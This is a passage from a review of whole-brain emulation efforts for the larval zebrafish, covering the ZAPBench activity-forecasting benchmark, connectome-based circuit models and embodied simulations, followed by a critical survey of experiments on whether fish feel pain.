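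The ZAPBench recording covers 72% of neurons on the usual estimate, 62% on the minimum for Fish1 and 51% on Janelia's count for Fish Fire&Wire. Janelia's count is the most relevant because it comes from the same animal. On that count, about 68,000 neurons in the wiring diagram have no activity trace. Some of them may lie outside the brain proper, in which case the recording covers a somewhat higher share of the brain itself. The number of recorded cells will also change. Lueckmann and colleagues expect the electron microscope images to show which of their 71,721 outlines contain two cells and which contain only part of one.

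### What the images leave out

An electron microscope shows a synapse's size but not its strength, which is how much it changes the voltage of the next cell. In samples from four regions, Svara and colleagues measured median contact areas of 0.10 to 0.18 square micrometres. Modellers can use size, or the number of synapses between two cells, as a rough guide to strength. But fixing the tissue preserves only its structure, and a synapse's effect also depends on two things that are lost: how readily it releases its vesicles, which is partly random, and how excitable the receiving cell is at that moment.

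A modeller must also know each synapse's sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits. In mammals the two types look different under an electron microscope, but zebrafish synapses show no such clear difference. Petkova and colleagues solved part of the problem by breeding a fish whose main excitatory and inhibitory neurons glowed in different colours. They matched about 41,000 of these neurons to the electron microscope images and used some to train a network, which then correctly classified 83% of synapses not used in training.

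They improved on this by assuming that all of an axon's synapses release the same main chemical. If the network labels all four synapses on an axon excitatory, the axon is excitatory with 87% probability. If it labels two excitatory and two inhibitory, the axon most likely (55%) belongs to a third class, which probably consists mostly of neuromodulatory cells. This way, they assigned a type to 21 million of the 30 million synapses. The ZAPBench fish had no coloured markers for excitatory and inhibitory neurons, so the labels for its map will probably have to come from other fish.

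Even when the neurotransmitter at a synapse is known, its effect depends on the receiving cell's receptors, so the same chemical can excite one neuron and inhibit another. Standard electron microscope images don't identify receptor molecules.

Some neurons pass current directly to each other through electrical synapses, which use tiny channels instead of vesicles. Svara and colleagues saw what were probably electrical synapses on the Mauthner cell, a giant neuron that triggers escapes, where the membranes of the two cells seemed to fuse. They suggested that some others might be visible, but their automated search covered only chemical synapses. A map made this way can show two directly coupled neurons as unconnected.

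Neuromodulators and other diffuse signals can act where there is no synapse. Petkova and colleagues found a possible case of this in a midbrain cluster that probably corresponds to part of the mammalian periaqueductal grey, a region that helps control responses to threats. Earlier recordings had linked the cluster's activity to heart rate. The team traced 111 of its 191 neurons and found no synaptic route, direct or indirect, to the motor neurons of the vagus nerve, which carries commands to the internal organs. Software had marked five synapses between the two groups, but all proved false.

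Petkova and colleagues concluded that the cluster does not control the vagus through synapses. The evidence against a direct link is fairly good, but they traced only a sparse sample of the vagal neurons' inputs, so they could have missed an indirect one. Some cells in the cluster make a neuropeptide, a signalling molecule that can act at a distance. If the cluster influences the heart that way, even a perfect map of synapses would not show it.

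A map of one fish cannot show which features are typical of the species and which are peculiar to that animal. Some of the layout is clearly regular. Hildebrand and colleagues compared 22 pairs of large neurons that run from the brain to the spinal cord, and could match left with right in all but one pair using only the shape and position of the axons. Fine wiring may vary more. In Fish1, the neurons that process water flow along the body differed between left and right in a way that might make the fish more sensitive to anticlockwise flow. Petkova and colleagues could not say whether other larvae share this bias.

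A map also depends on the age of the fish. In Fish1, each of the two ganglia that carry signals from the flow sensors on the trunk contained about 75 connected neurons and about 50 immature ones that had not yet formed significant connections. A map of a fish a few days older might include many of these as working parts of the circuit. Fruit fly researchers can already compare finished maps of a male and a female, which Januszewski and Jain note lets them begin to measure variation between individuals. Nobody can do the same for whole larval zebrafish brains until at least two maps are finished, preferably from fish of the same age.

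## Is any current model an emulation of a larval zebrafish?

No published model of the larva meets even Zanichelli and colleagues' minimal standard for an emulation. The existing models are of three kinds. Forecasting models predict the fluorescence of tens of thousands of neurons without representing any synapses. Circuit models use real wiring but cover only a small part of the brain. Embodied models swim convincingly in virtual water, but their brains are either averaged populations of cells or artificial networks not based on the fish's anatomy.

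### Forecasting brain activity

In the ZAPBench contest, a model receives a stretch of the two-hour recording and predicts the next 32 frames, about 29 seconds, for each of the 71,721 cells. The model receives 4 frames (3.7 seconds) in the short-context version and 256 (just under four minutes) in the long-context version. Lueckmann and colleagues split the data from eight of the nine stimulus conditions into 70% for training, 10% for choosing between models and 20% for the final test. They kept the ninth, in which the fish steers by light, entirely for testing.

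The score is the mean absolute error (MAE), calculated separately for each number of frames ahead, h:

MAE(h) = (1/TN) Σₜ Σₙ |predicted − recorded|

N is the number of cells and T is the number of starting points in the test. If a model predicts a brightness change of 0.25 for a cell and the recording shows 0.30, that cell's error is 0.05.

Lueckmann and colleagues compared five models with two naive forecasts that need no training. One predicts that each cell will stay at its recent average. The other predicts that each cell will repeat its average response to that point in the stimulus cycle, regardless of its recent activity. The models mostly did better. But with a short context of a few seconds of recorded brain activity, only 53 of 120 runs (five models, trained three times each and tested on eight conditions) beat the stimulus average at 32 frames ahead. The comparison is a little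 unfair, because the stimulus average uses information about what the fish is about to see, which four of the five models did not have.

The problem disappeared with long context, perhaps because many of the conditions repeat about every 64 frames. A context of 256 frames contains roughly four cycles, so a model can continue the pattern from a cell's own past. Time-Mix, one of the five models, predicts each cell only from that cell's own past, using the same formula for every cell. With long context, it scored about as well as the most elaborate model in the contest. But a model in which neurons never affect one another cannot be reproducing the causes of brain activity, however accurate its forecasts are.

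Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) built the most elaborate model, described in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*. They fed the video directly to a U-Net, an image-processing network, with 18 million adjustable weights, instead of first extracting a trace for each cell. With short context, its error one frame ahead was about 8% lower than that of the best trace-based model. To find out why, the team gave each cell a uniform brightness, which made no difference, and then swapped the traces between cells at random, which raised the average error from 0.0267 to 0.0272. The U-Net was evidently using patterns of activity across cells, which can improve a forecast without revealing which cells drive which.

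Immer and colleagues also tried training the U-Net on other larvae first. This usually helps in machine learning, but here the error was 0.0257 with no extra fish and 0.0259 with either two or eight. Adding about 14% more data from the same fish lowered it to 0.0253. The team suspects that signal and noise levels differ too much between recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that one failed attempt is weak evidence about whether learning across individuals can work.

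AI systems wrote the later entries. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that generates programs, tests them and builds on the best. Its ZAPBench program beat every earlier model, including the U-Net, except at one frame ahead. *Aster* (2026) reports that another such system matched the U-Net's one-frame error of 0.0182 with 190 times less computing. The U-Net had trained for 36 hours on 16 high-end chips, while Aster's programs had at most three hours on one weaker chip.

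A perfect score is impossible because brains are partly random. Synapses release their vesicles unpredictably, and nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from this noise. The randomness also makes MAE a poor test of emulation. Suppose a cell lights up (value 1) at random 30% of the time and is otherwise dark (value 0). A forecast of permanent darkness has an average error of 0.3. A faithful emulation would also light up 30% of the time, but independently of the real cell, so its average error would be higher, at 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Running the emulation many times and submitting the median would lower its error to 0.3, but the example shows that MAE gives better scores to cautious forecasts than to realistic ones. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that MAE captures little of how activity is distributed, and suggest adding measures of whether predicted activity fluctuates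 as real activity does.

The model's errors tended to be larger in the pallium, the region that includes the cortex in mammals. This may partly reflect greater activity there, since error tends to rise with activity. Even so, inaccuracy in the pallium is a problem if the question is eventually what the fish feels.

### The Sparse Brain Model

*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues, 2025) addresses sensory input and behaviour, both of which the U-Net lacks. Its Sparse Brain Model first converts calcium traces into estimated probabilities that each cell spikes in a given third of a second. It then predicts the next step from the previous four seconds and from what the fish is seeing. The model uses attention, a mechanism borrowed from language models that calculates how much weight to give other items when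 processing each one. To limit computation, it sorts neurons into clusters and calculates these weights only within each cluster.

The team trained the model on the 2018 collection of whole-brain recordings and tested it on a fish that was not in the training data. Its mean absolute error one step ahead was below 0.02. The ZAPBench record is a similar number, but it measures error in predicting brightness rather than spike probability, and on different fish. If most cells are silent most of the time, a forecast of zero everywhere might also score well, and the published results include no such baseline. The successful transfer to a new fish is more interesting, as is the model's stability when it runs on its own predictions, with error growing more slowly than the number of steps.

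The model's "dynamic connectome layer" uses cells' activity and positions to infer how they influence one another, and recalculates these influences at every step. The name could mislead, because the layer contains no anatomical wiring.

A separate network translates brain activity into behaviour. Its predictions for the unseen fish had an average correlation of 0.42 with what the fish did, or about 18% of the variation (0.42²). Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues also searched for patterns of neural activity that would make this network produce new behaviours, and found many. Nobody has tried these patterns in a living larva. Such a search can easily find inputs that work only because of the network's errors, so for now the new behaviours are only predictions about the fish.

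### Circuits with real wiring

A brief burst of signals makes a larva's eyes jump to a new position, and neurons in the brainstem must then fire steadily to hold them there. Vishwanathan and colleagues traced this system in a block of brainstem that made up 2–3% of one larva's brain and contained about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the resulting model as a proof of concept for simulating zebrafish circuits from a connectome.

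The model gives each neuron a firing rate and leaves out individual spikes. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is the number of synapses between them, as a share of all the synapses that neuron i receives:

wᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / Σₖ nᵢₖ

If 5 of a cell's 100 incoming synapses come from one neighbour, that neighbour's weight is 0.05. Earlier studies of the cells' transmitters helped determine which connections excite and which inhibit. The model is linear, so doubling the input doubles the response. Real neurons behave this way only over a limited range.

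The team then compared the model with calcium recordings from 20 other larvae. For each population of neurons, they measured how strongly firing changed with eye position. The model reproduced the spread of these sensitivities, although its wiring came from a single fish. This is better evidence of shared causes than any ZAPBench score, because the model produced the right activity from a structure based mostly on anatomy. But the comparison was at the level of populations, so the model might still be wrong about many individual cells. The function is also narrow. Popular Science's *Mapping the shifting gaze of ‘fishlets’* puts the whole eye-movement system at only about 500 neurons.

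The Fish1.5 team, whose partial map has matching activity data, modelled how the larva gathers evidence about visual motion. They found that cells with similar shapes in the front of the hindbrain had similar activity. As in the Fish1 hindbrain circuit, the wiring between these cell types included mutual excitation and inhibition across the midline. It also included cells that inhibit other inhibitory cells. The researchers trained a classifier to infer a neuron's function from its shape, applied it to a whole-brain map without activity data, and found the same pattern of connections there.

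They then built a biophysical model of the circuit, and new experiments in living fish confirmed its predictions. This was about as demanding a test as any larval model has faced, because the data did not exist when the model was built. The classifier could be just as valuable, because nearly half of the neurons in Fish Fire&Wire have no activity trace, and their shapes might help to make up for the missing data.

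Other circuit models cover more of the brain in less detail. *Dual-axis attribution of zebrafish tectal microcircuits for energy-efficient and robust neurocomputing* (2026) represents the larva's visual and motor pathways with 52 nodes. Each node is a category of neuron, and each connection is the probability that a cell in one category contacts a cell in another. Such a model can show whether signals get from the eye to the motor system, but none of its nodes corresponds to a particular neuron in a particular fish.

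### Fish with virtual bodies

simZFish is a simulated six-day-old larva, 4 millimetres long, with two cameras for eyes and a tail driven by six motors. It reproduces the optomotor response, in which a fish swims to hold its position when the scene drifts. Its artificial retina detects motion in four directions and passes the signals to model neurons in the pretectum, a visual area of the brain. These drive command neurons in the hindbrain, which set how often the fish swims and which way it turns. Each unit in the network represents the average firing rate of a population of similar cells. The designers derived the circuit from calcium recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 larvae and from the behaviour of 38.

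Robohub's *Simulated zebrafish and a vision-equipped robotic fish* (2026), written by members of the team, describes two results that a brain model without a body could not have produced. When the circuit received input from the whole visual field, signals from different parts of the scene cancelled each other out and the response failed. The response returned when the team restricted the input to the lower rear part of the field, which drives it most strongly in real larvae. The position of the eyes may therefore explain some of the brain's wiring.

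The other result was a failure. The team showed simZFish's two eyes motion in opposite directions, a stimulus not used to build the model. The simulated fish turned sharply, while real larvae barely turned at all. The researchers then used a microscope to record tens of thousands of neurons and found subtypes of pretectal cells that they had overlooked. A second version of the model, which included these cells, behaved much more like a real fish. The first version had also looked lifelike until the team tested it with a stimulus outside its original data.

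The team also put the circuit into an 80-centimetre robot, ZBot, and released it in a Swiss river. With its visual circuit on, the robot stayed in view of a drone for 58 seconds, compared with about 37 when it swam blind and 20 when it drifted. The designers say this proves that vision alone can keep a swimmer in place against a current. These figures exclude about half the trials, in which the robot hit something or lost its signal. The robot is also some 200 times as long as a larva, and water behaves quite differently at that scale, so the experiment is a reasonable test of the circuit's logic but a poor test of how a larva swims.

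Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, modelled how a larva behaves when swimming does not change what it sees. The larva struggles for a while, gives up, and later tries again. Earlier experiments had linked giving up to astrocytes, a type of glial cell. Neurons that release noradrenaline signal each failed attempt, and calcium slowly builds up in the astrocytes. When the calcium passes a certain level, the astrocytes activate neurons that suppress swimming.

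The virtual fish of Keller and colleagues learns to alternate in the same way, through a reward for changes in how surprising its situation is. The team first trained a predictor in a virtual world where swimming works, so that it learned what each movement should do, and then froze it. They moved the fish to a world where swimming has no effect, and a second predictor learned the new rules. The two predictors disagree when the fish swims in vain and agree when it rests. If ε is the current disagreement and ε̂ a running average of recent disagreement, then

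reward = |ε̂ − ε|

A fish that only struggles or only rests soon gets no reward, because the average catches up, so it does best by switching between the two. A small penalty for effort also encourages it to try resting.

Keller and colleagues regard ε as the equivalent of the noradrenaline signal and the running average as the equivalent of the astrocytes, but the model contains no simulated astrocytes. Its brain is an LSTM, a general-purpose recurrent network developed for tasks such as processing language, and none of its connections come from a fish.

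To compare this network with real brains, the team used recordings of larvae around the moment of giving up and paired each recorded cell with the artificial unit whose activity correlated with it best. The model accounted for nearly all the variation that any model could explain, and it did better than agents trained with other rewards and an untrained network. This is good evidence that some of the network's internal signals rise and fall as the fish's do at that moment, but weak evidence about individual cells, because the team averaged activity over many such moments and the procedure as they describe it lets any number of cells share one artificial unit. Larvae also respond so uniformly that the correlation between one fish and another was almost 100%, so a few well-timed signals could match many cells.

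Schrafft, in *Embodied AI*, quotes Leo Kozachkov, one of the model's creators, as saying that the model can "emulate brain behavior" by pursuing its own goal "without any previous training". The paper, however, describes extensive training, with the alternating behaviour appearing by about 10 million simulated steps. Perhaps Kozachkov meant that nobody trained the model on recordings of fish. The model is a simulation rather than an emulation under Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, because the processes inside an LSTM are not those inside a larva.

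### Why lifelike behaviour proves little

The "digital sphinx", a simulated fly that walked under the control of a worm's connectome, is the clearest warning about models of this kind. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the sphinx's creators posted a preprint two weeks after Eon Systems announced its virtual fly. The worm's network stayed fixed, and all the learning took place in the artificial network that turned its signals into leg movements, so Tuthill and the rest of the team argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain without making the fly walk any worse.

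They did not run that test, and one of the paper's reviewers told them they should have. Another noted that worms crawl with a rhythmic motion, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. A third suspected that the method would be harder to apply to behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. These fair criticisms limit what we can learn from the sphinx about connectomes in general. But we still can't infer a realistic brain from a realistic walk, since even a worm circuit that supplied a rhythm would be nothing like a fly's brain.

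The logic is that of any diagnostic test. A symptom that is common among healthy people tells a doctor little. For a model that behaves realistically,

odds of emulation after the test = odds before × P(realistic, if an emulation) / P(realistic, if not)

Suppose 90% of true emulations would walk like a fly, and so would 80% of models that engineers trained to walk without regard to the fly's brain. Seeing a model walk like a fly would then multiply the odds that it is an emulation by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. The sphinx suggests that the second percentage is high whenever a trainable network sits between brain and body. Eon Systems calls the visual signals in its fly's brain "somewhat decorative" because they do not yet affect the body's behavior much.

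The same reasoning applies strongly to the virtual fish with the LSTM. Its swimming is weak evidence because its designers trained the whole network to produce behavior. The reasoning applies less to simZFish, whose circuit came from recordings and which was tested with a stimulus it had not been built to handle. Few wrong models would respond correctly to such a stimulus, and the first version of simZFish responded incorrectly.

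One of the sphinx's reviewers asked how anyone could have spotted the problem if the brain had been a fly's. A simple check is to shuffle the connectome and retrain. If the body moves just as well, the movement didn't depend on the specific wiring. Another approach is to test methods on a simulated fish, whose wiring is known because somebody programmed it. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) does this with a simulated zebrafish, testing methods that infer mechanisms from activity.

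The most direct test of an emulation is whether it responds to interference as the larva's brain does. For example, switching off the same group of neurons in each should change their activity in the same way. Experimenters can already stimulate chosen regions of a larva's brain with light, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe a system that does this in a freely swimming fish when it pauses, while filming the whole brain. Reliable control of single neurons is still difficult. The ZAPBench recording includes no interference of this kind, so even a flawless forecast of it would not show whether a model passes this test.

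### How the models score

The table sets each family against the five minimum requirements for an emulation.

| Requirement | Forecasting models | Circuit models | Embodied models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately all neurons | partly: 71,721 cells in ZAPBench | no: one region or pathway | no |
| Accurate synaptic connectome | no | partly: within one region | no |
| Diverse cell types | no | partly | partly in simZFish; no in the LSTM fish |
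| Point neurons or finer | no | no in the eye-movement model; possibly in the hindbrain model | no |
| Timescale of spikes | no: steps of 0.3 to 0.9 seconds | no in the eye-movement model; possibly in the hindbrain model | no |

The hindbrain model is probably the closest in kind to an emulation, but it would need to be extended to the whole brain. The forecasting models already cover the whole brain, but more data or computing would not turn them into emulations, because their training does not require them to have the brain's internal structure. A forecaster could still serve an emulation project as a standard that any mechanistic model should match.

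No larval zebrafish model yet combines nearly all the neurons with measured wiring and spiking activity, as the fruit fly model of Shiu and colleagues does. Fly models are ahead mainly because the fly connectome was ready first.

### A model of the whole connectome

No whole-brain model based on the Fish Fire&Wire connectome seems to have been published. Janelia lists brain-wide models constrained by wiring among the project's main goals, so work on them is presumably under way. Chen's 2026 abstract describes a more modest plan to use the data to confirm or rule out theories about particular circuits, including those for motor control and for learning in the cerebellum.

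Computing power is not the obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes up to 4 million operations a second and 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, the larva's 140,000 neurons would need about 0.6 trillion operations a second and 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary graphics card can supply. It would probably need less memory, since its neurons have far fewer synapses than a mouse's.

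A team could therefore apply the fly method today by taking the draft wiring, placing an integrate-and-fire neuron at every cell body, and guessing which cells excite and which inhibit. The resulting model would run, but it would not yet meet the minimal standard, because the draft still contains uncorrected errors and the cell types are incomplete. Both problems should shrink as proofreading continues. A candidate that meets the standard could follow within months of a finished map, if modellers can also work out which cells excite and which inhibit.

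The public may not see an emulation of a larval zebrafish for some time, because the embargo on outside laboratories' papers lasts until December 2027, though it may not apply to the team that made the map. The first candidate will also be hard to check against the ZAPBench recording of the same fish, which is too slow to show spike times and misses about half the neurons in the map.

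## What do experiments on fish pain show?

Experiments on juvenile and adult fish show that an injury can disturb a fish's behaviour for hours, and that painkillers reduce the disturbance. These experiments do not yet show that the fish feels anything. Rats that have lost all of the brain above the midbrain still lick their wounds and bite at needles. Some of the best-known results in fish also come from groups of only five animals. Researchers have proposed experiments that could provide better evidence, but nobody has established that even humans need feeling to do the tasks involved.

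### Acid in a trout's lips

In the early 2000s Lynne Sneddon and colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland found nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to damaging stimuli, on the head of the rainbow trout. In *The Evidence for Pain in Fish*, Sneddon (2003) tested whether stimulating them would disturb the fish's behaviour, and whether morphine would prevent this. She trained 25 trout to come to a feeding ring when a light came on, and divided them into five groups of five. Under anaesthetic, one group received an injection of weak (0.1%) acetic acid in the lips, and another received the same acid plus morphine. The other three received salt water, morphine alone or handling alone. After half an hour's recovery, Sneddon observed each fish for 15 minutes and offered it food, repeating this until it ate.

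The trout given acid rocked from side to side on their pectoral fins while resting on the gravel. They also rubbed their lips against the gravel and the tank walls. Fish in the three comparison groups did neither.

| Group average | Acid | Acid and morphine | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until eating | about 170 minutes | about 80 minutes | about 80 minutes |
| Rocking, per minute | 0.53 | 0.02 | none |
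| Lip-rubbing, per minute | 0.80 | 0.09 | none |
| Gill beats per minute (about 52 before treatment) | about 93 | about 67 | about 67 |

The acid had no detectable effect on how much the fish swam or sheltered, but with five fish per group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Sneddon argued that rocking and rubbing are too complex to be simple reflexes and concluded that fish can probably perceive pain. In *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, Elwood (2021) describes an earlier version of the experiment that also used bee venom, and writes that the rubbing influenced his thinking most.

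Reflexes and other unfelt responses could produce nearly the same results. As long as acid remained in the lips, the nociceptors would keep firing, and circuits in the brainstem could make the gills beat faster and trigger the rubbing. Morphine could reduce these responses by damping the signals before they reached any part of the brain that might produce feeling. Sedation is a less likely explanation for morphine's effect, because fish given only morphine swam and fed much like the other comparison fish.

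The results of a companion experiment, *Novel Object Test*, are harder to explain as a lip reflex. Trout normally avoid unfamiliar objects. Trout injected with acid avoided them much less, perhaps because the injury took up their attention, and morphine restored the avoidance.

### A test for misleading evidence

Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, proposed checking whether each supposed sign of pain also occurs in subjects that presumably feel nothing. They chose plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a forebrain, and humans who are unaware of a stimulus, for example because they are asleep or anaesthetised or because it appears too briefly to notice. If these subjects can produce a response, Mason and Lavery call it a "red herring".

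As with lifelike movement in a brain model, a response is evidence of sentience only if it is more likely in a fish that feels than in one that does not. A response that is equally likely in both does not change the odds of sentience, and neither do ten such responses together. This is a problem for those who argue that fish feel pain, because they often present a list of signs and argue that the signs are convincing together even if no single one is.

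Most of the trout results fail the test. Rats without a forebrain turn towards a wound, lick it and attack whatever caused it. Morphine weakens the tail reflex even in rats with a severed spinal cord. A local anaesthetic dulls the reaction to a lit match in mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The novel object experiment does not clearly pass either. People startle more strongly after a distressing picture even when it is shown too briefly for them to see, so one stimulus can change the response to another without awareness.

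The delay in feeding may be the strongest part of the trout evidence. Mason and Lavery quote a description of rats without a forebrain that went back to grooming as soon as the noxious stimulus stopped. Intact rats kept licking the injury and avoided the experimenter. Sneddon's trout went without food for nearly three hours, which seems closer to how the intact rats behaved. But she did not record from the trout's nerves during that time, so the acid may have been stimulating those nerves throughout.

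The test has limits. It assumes that a rat without a forebrain feels nothing, which most researchers accept but nobody can verify. A response will also rarely be exactly as likely without feeling as with it, because an intact animal may respond for longer or more flexibly than a severed spinal cord. And a fish that shows only "red herrings" could still be in pain. Evidence that fails the test leaves people's existing views on fish pain about the same, and those views depend heavily on what they think a brain needs in order to feel.

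### The dose study in adult zebrafish

Adult zebrafish also react to acid. Correia, Cunha and colleagues (2011), in *A Novel Behavioral Fish Model of Nociception for Testing Analgesics*, injected the lips of anaesthetised males with salt water (14 fish), 5% acetic acid (6 fish) or 10% acetic acid (8 fish). Starting half an hour later, electrodes in the water counted each fish's tail-flips for 80 minutes. Some zebrafish are much more active than others, so the team compared each fish with its own activity before the injection. Both strengths of acid reduced activity, and the stronger acid reduced it more. Separate trials with a video camera confirmed the effect of the 10% dose.

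The team then gave other fish morphine before the acid, at 3 or 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Both doses partly prevented the fall in activity. Their effects did not differ significantly overall, though the higher dose worked better late in the recording. Adding naloxone, a drug that blocks the receptors morphine acts on, removed most of the benefit. *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* cites another zebrafish study with a similar pattern, in which 10% acid simplified the fish's swimming paths the most and 1% the least.

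This is stronger pharmacological evidence than the trout study. Morphine alone did not make the zebrafish more active, so it was not acting as a stimulant, and the naloxone result ties its effect to opioid receptors. But we would expect the same results if the fish had nociception without feeling. Stronger acid makes nociceptors fire more, and morphine can act on opioid receptors in the spinal cord as well as the brain. Correia and colleagues describe the experiment as a model of nociception.

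A half-gram zebrafish given the 10% solution received about 1 milligram of acid per gram of body weight, roughly 600 times as much as Sneddon's trout. Tissue damage or general illness could explain some of the zebrafish's fall in activity, although illness alone would not explain why morphine helped. The trout swam as much as before while the zebrafish slowed down, so even if both felt pain, a change in swimming is not a reliable sign of it across species.

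### Paying a price

An animal that gives up something it wants in order to avoid harm seems to be weighing one against the other, which a simple reflex cannot do. Rose, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2014), in *Can fish really feel pain?*, list an experiment by Millsopp and Laming in which goldfish received electric shocks in the part of the tank where they fed. Millsopp and Laming varied the strength of the shock and the time since the last meal. The fish tried to feed less often when the shocks were stronger and more often when they had gone longer without food. Millsopp and Laming thought that a conscious decision might be involved. Faunalytics' *Challenging Fish Sentience Denial With Science*, which summarises a reply to the sceptics by Sneddon and nine colleagues, reports that goldfish avoided a place where they had been shocked even when it was the only place with food.

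A very simple mechanism could make the same trade-off. Suppose a fish enters the feeding area whenever

a × hunger − b × shock > threshold

where a and b are fixed numbers. Hungrier fish would then put up with stronger shocks, and nothing in the calculation requires feeling. Hunger also changes responses in animals that presumably feel nothing. Rats without a forebrain take in more sugar water when they have gone without food, which is why Mason and Lavery count this kind of result as a red herring. A stricter experiment would make the fish choose before it could sense either the food or the shock, so that it had to compare them from memory.

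Zebrafish may also give up better surroundings to reach a painkiller. In work that Sneddon has described, fish injected with acid spent more time in a barren chamber, which they would normally avoid, when its water contained a painkiller. If this is right, it is among the most suggestive findings in adult fish, because the injured fish must have valued the drug more than better surroundings. But Mason and Lavery call the work unpublished, so other researchers cannot check its sample sizes or controls.

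Injured fish might also spend more time in the chamber with the drug for a simpler reason. Woodlice gather in damp places partly because they walk more slowly there, without needing to know where the damp is. Similarly, an irritated fish might swim restlessly until it happened to enter the chamber with the drug, then slow down as its lips went numb, without having looked for relief. Experimenters could test this by removing the drug and seeing whether injured fish still returned to the chamber. Even if they did, the fish might have learned only to link a place with reduced nociception, which does not require awareness either.

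### Learning to avoid harm

Fish learn quickly from harmful events. Sneddon cites experiments in which goldfish learned to avoid electric shocks, and angling experiments from 1970 in which carp and pike learned to avoid hooks. In a shuttlebox, a tank with two compartments, fish learn to swim to the other side when they detect a signal that comes before a shock. A fixed reflex cannot explain this learning, because the fish's behaviour changes with experience.

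However, animals can learn without feeling. Rats with severed spinal cords learn to hold up a hind leg when lowering it brings a shock, and then learn faster with the other leg. Cats with the forebrain and midbrain removed have learned which of two tones predicted a shock, and relearned it when experimenters switched the tones. Rose and colleagues add that fish can learn to avoid harm without a forebrain. Shuttlebox results therefore fail Mason and Lavery's test, and if fish do feel pain in the forebrain, they evidently do not need that feeling to learn to avoid harm.

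One older goldfish experiment is harder to dismiss. The fish could predict whether a shock was coming from whether two lights matched. Jumping over a hurdle changed the lights, and the fish learned to jump to get the safe signal. The signal had apparently become a reward or punishment in its own right, and the philosopher-biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed that this kind of learning requires sentience. Mason and Lavery say that if future research supports the proposal, the goldfish's jumping would be good evidence of pain. Nobody yet knows whether a spinal cord or an unaware human could learn the same thing.

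### Tasks that might require feeling

Mason and Lavery looked for abilities that their unfeeling subjects seem to lack, such as holding information in mind. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their view. They can still reach around an obstacle there, but not if they have to wait two seconds after it is shown. This suggests awareness helps people use information that is no longer in front of them.

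Another possible sign of feeling is learning a new, arbitrary action for a reward. A spinal cord can adjust a leg movement it already makes, but there is no good evidence that it can learn a movement unrelated to its reflexes. Fish can learn such actions; for example, trainers have taught Siamese fighting fish to swim through hoops for a chance to display to a rival, and goldfish to push a lever for food. To test whether such learning requires feeling, Mason and Lavery suggest giving people a lever, a button and a switch, and rewarding one choice with something pleasant that they cannot consciously detect. If people never learned to prefer that choice, the fish results would be much more persuasive. If they did learn to prefer it, this kind of learning would not be evidence that fish feel.

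The most promising idea may be to train animals to report their internal state. In drug research, rats learn to press one lever after receiving a drug that causes anxiety and another when they have not had it. When these rats encounter a cat, they press the drug lever, as if the two states felt alike. A fish could learn to swim left after a mildly irritating injection and right after a harmless one. Experimenters could then give it an unfamiliar kind of injury, with and without a painkiller, and see which way it swims.

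Unaware people can also make correct choices while believing that they are guessing, but they seem to reach 60–70% accuracy at best. Mason and Lavery therefore suggest requiring more than 90% from the fish. A subject with 70% accuracy would have less than a 1% chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 trials right. The experiment could also penalise wrong answers, let the fish decline to answer, and add a delay between the injection wearing off and the choice.

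Mason and Lavery's other proposals adapt tests of self-recognition and memory. Cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, seem to recognise themselves in mirrors. Mason and Lavery regard this as strong evidence that the wrasse is aware of what it sees and how its body moves, but not that it can suffer. They therefore propose putting two marks on a fish's head, visible to it only in a mirror, and making one of them uncomfortable. Later the fish would see harmless copies of both marks on its own tail. If it reacted more strongly to the copy of the uncomfortable mark, but not when that copy was on the tank wall, it would have connected an unpleasant state with its own body. They suggest a similar change to memory tests, in which a fish would have to recall what state it was in when it visited a place.

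These experiments would be difficult, and some fish may fail them for reasons unrelated to pain. A fish with a poor memory, for example, could fail and still suffer. Researchers would therefore learn more from a success than from a failure.

### Replication, sample size and definitions

Rose and colleagues make the most detailed case against the fish experiments. They begin with a 2008 study in which Newby and Stevens repeated the trout experiment with the same species and similar tanks, temperature and food. The injected fish breathed faster, as in the original experiment, but they did not rock or rub their lips, and they ate at the first opportunity, 15 minutes after the injection.

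Sneddon replied that Newby and Stevens had used 5% acid where the original experiment used 0.1%, and that the stronger acid would have destroyed the nerves that should have responded. Rose and colleagues answered that Sneddon's group itself used 2% acid in trout, and 5% or more in carp and zebrafish. Correia's zebrafish showed a graded response to 5% and 10% acid, which also counts against the idea that such doses simply stop the nerves from responding, at least in that species. Stevens co-authored both the Correia study and Rose and colleagues' critique, so the two sides agree on some of the data and differ mainly on what it means.

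Newby and Stevens had also injected their fish without anaesthetic. Rose and colleagues suspect that the fish in Sneddon's original experiment rocked because they lost their balance as the anaesthetic wore off. But Sneddon's comparison fish received the same anaesthetic and did not rock, so that explanation works only if the acid made the after-effects worse. A fair replication would have matched both the acid and the anaesthetic.

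Other experiments gave mixed results. In later work by Newby's group, every goldfish injected in the cheek with 0.7% acid rubbed against the tank for more than an hour, and morphine in the water changed how much they rubbed. Only two of five carp rubbed after much stronger acid, and winter flounder did not rub at all. Sneddon had suggested in 2003 that signs of pain might differ between species. That may be true, but it also lets researchers decide after an experiment that whichever behaviour happened to change was the sign of pain. Rose and colleagues accuse the field of doing this. Researchers could answer the charge by naming in advance the behaviour they expect to change.

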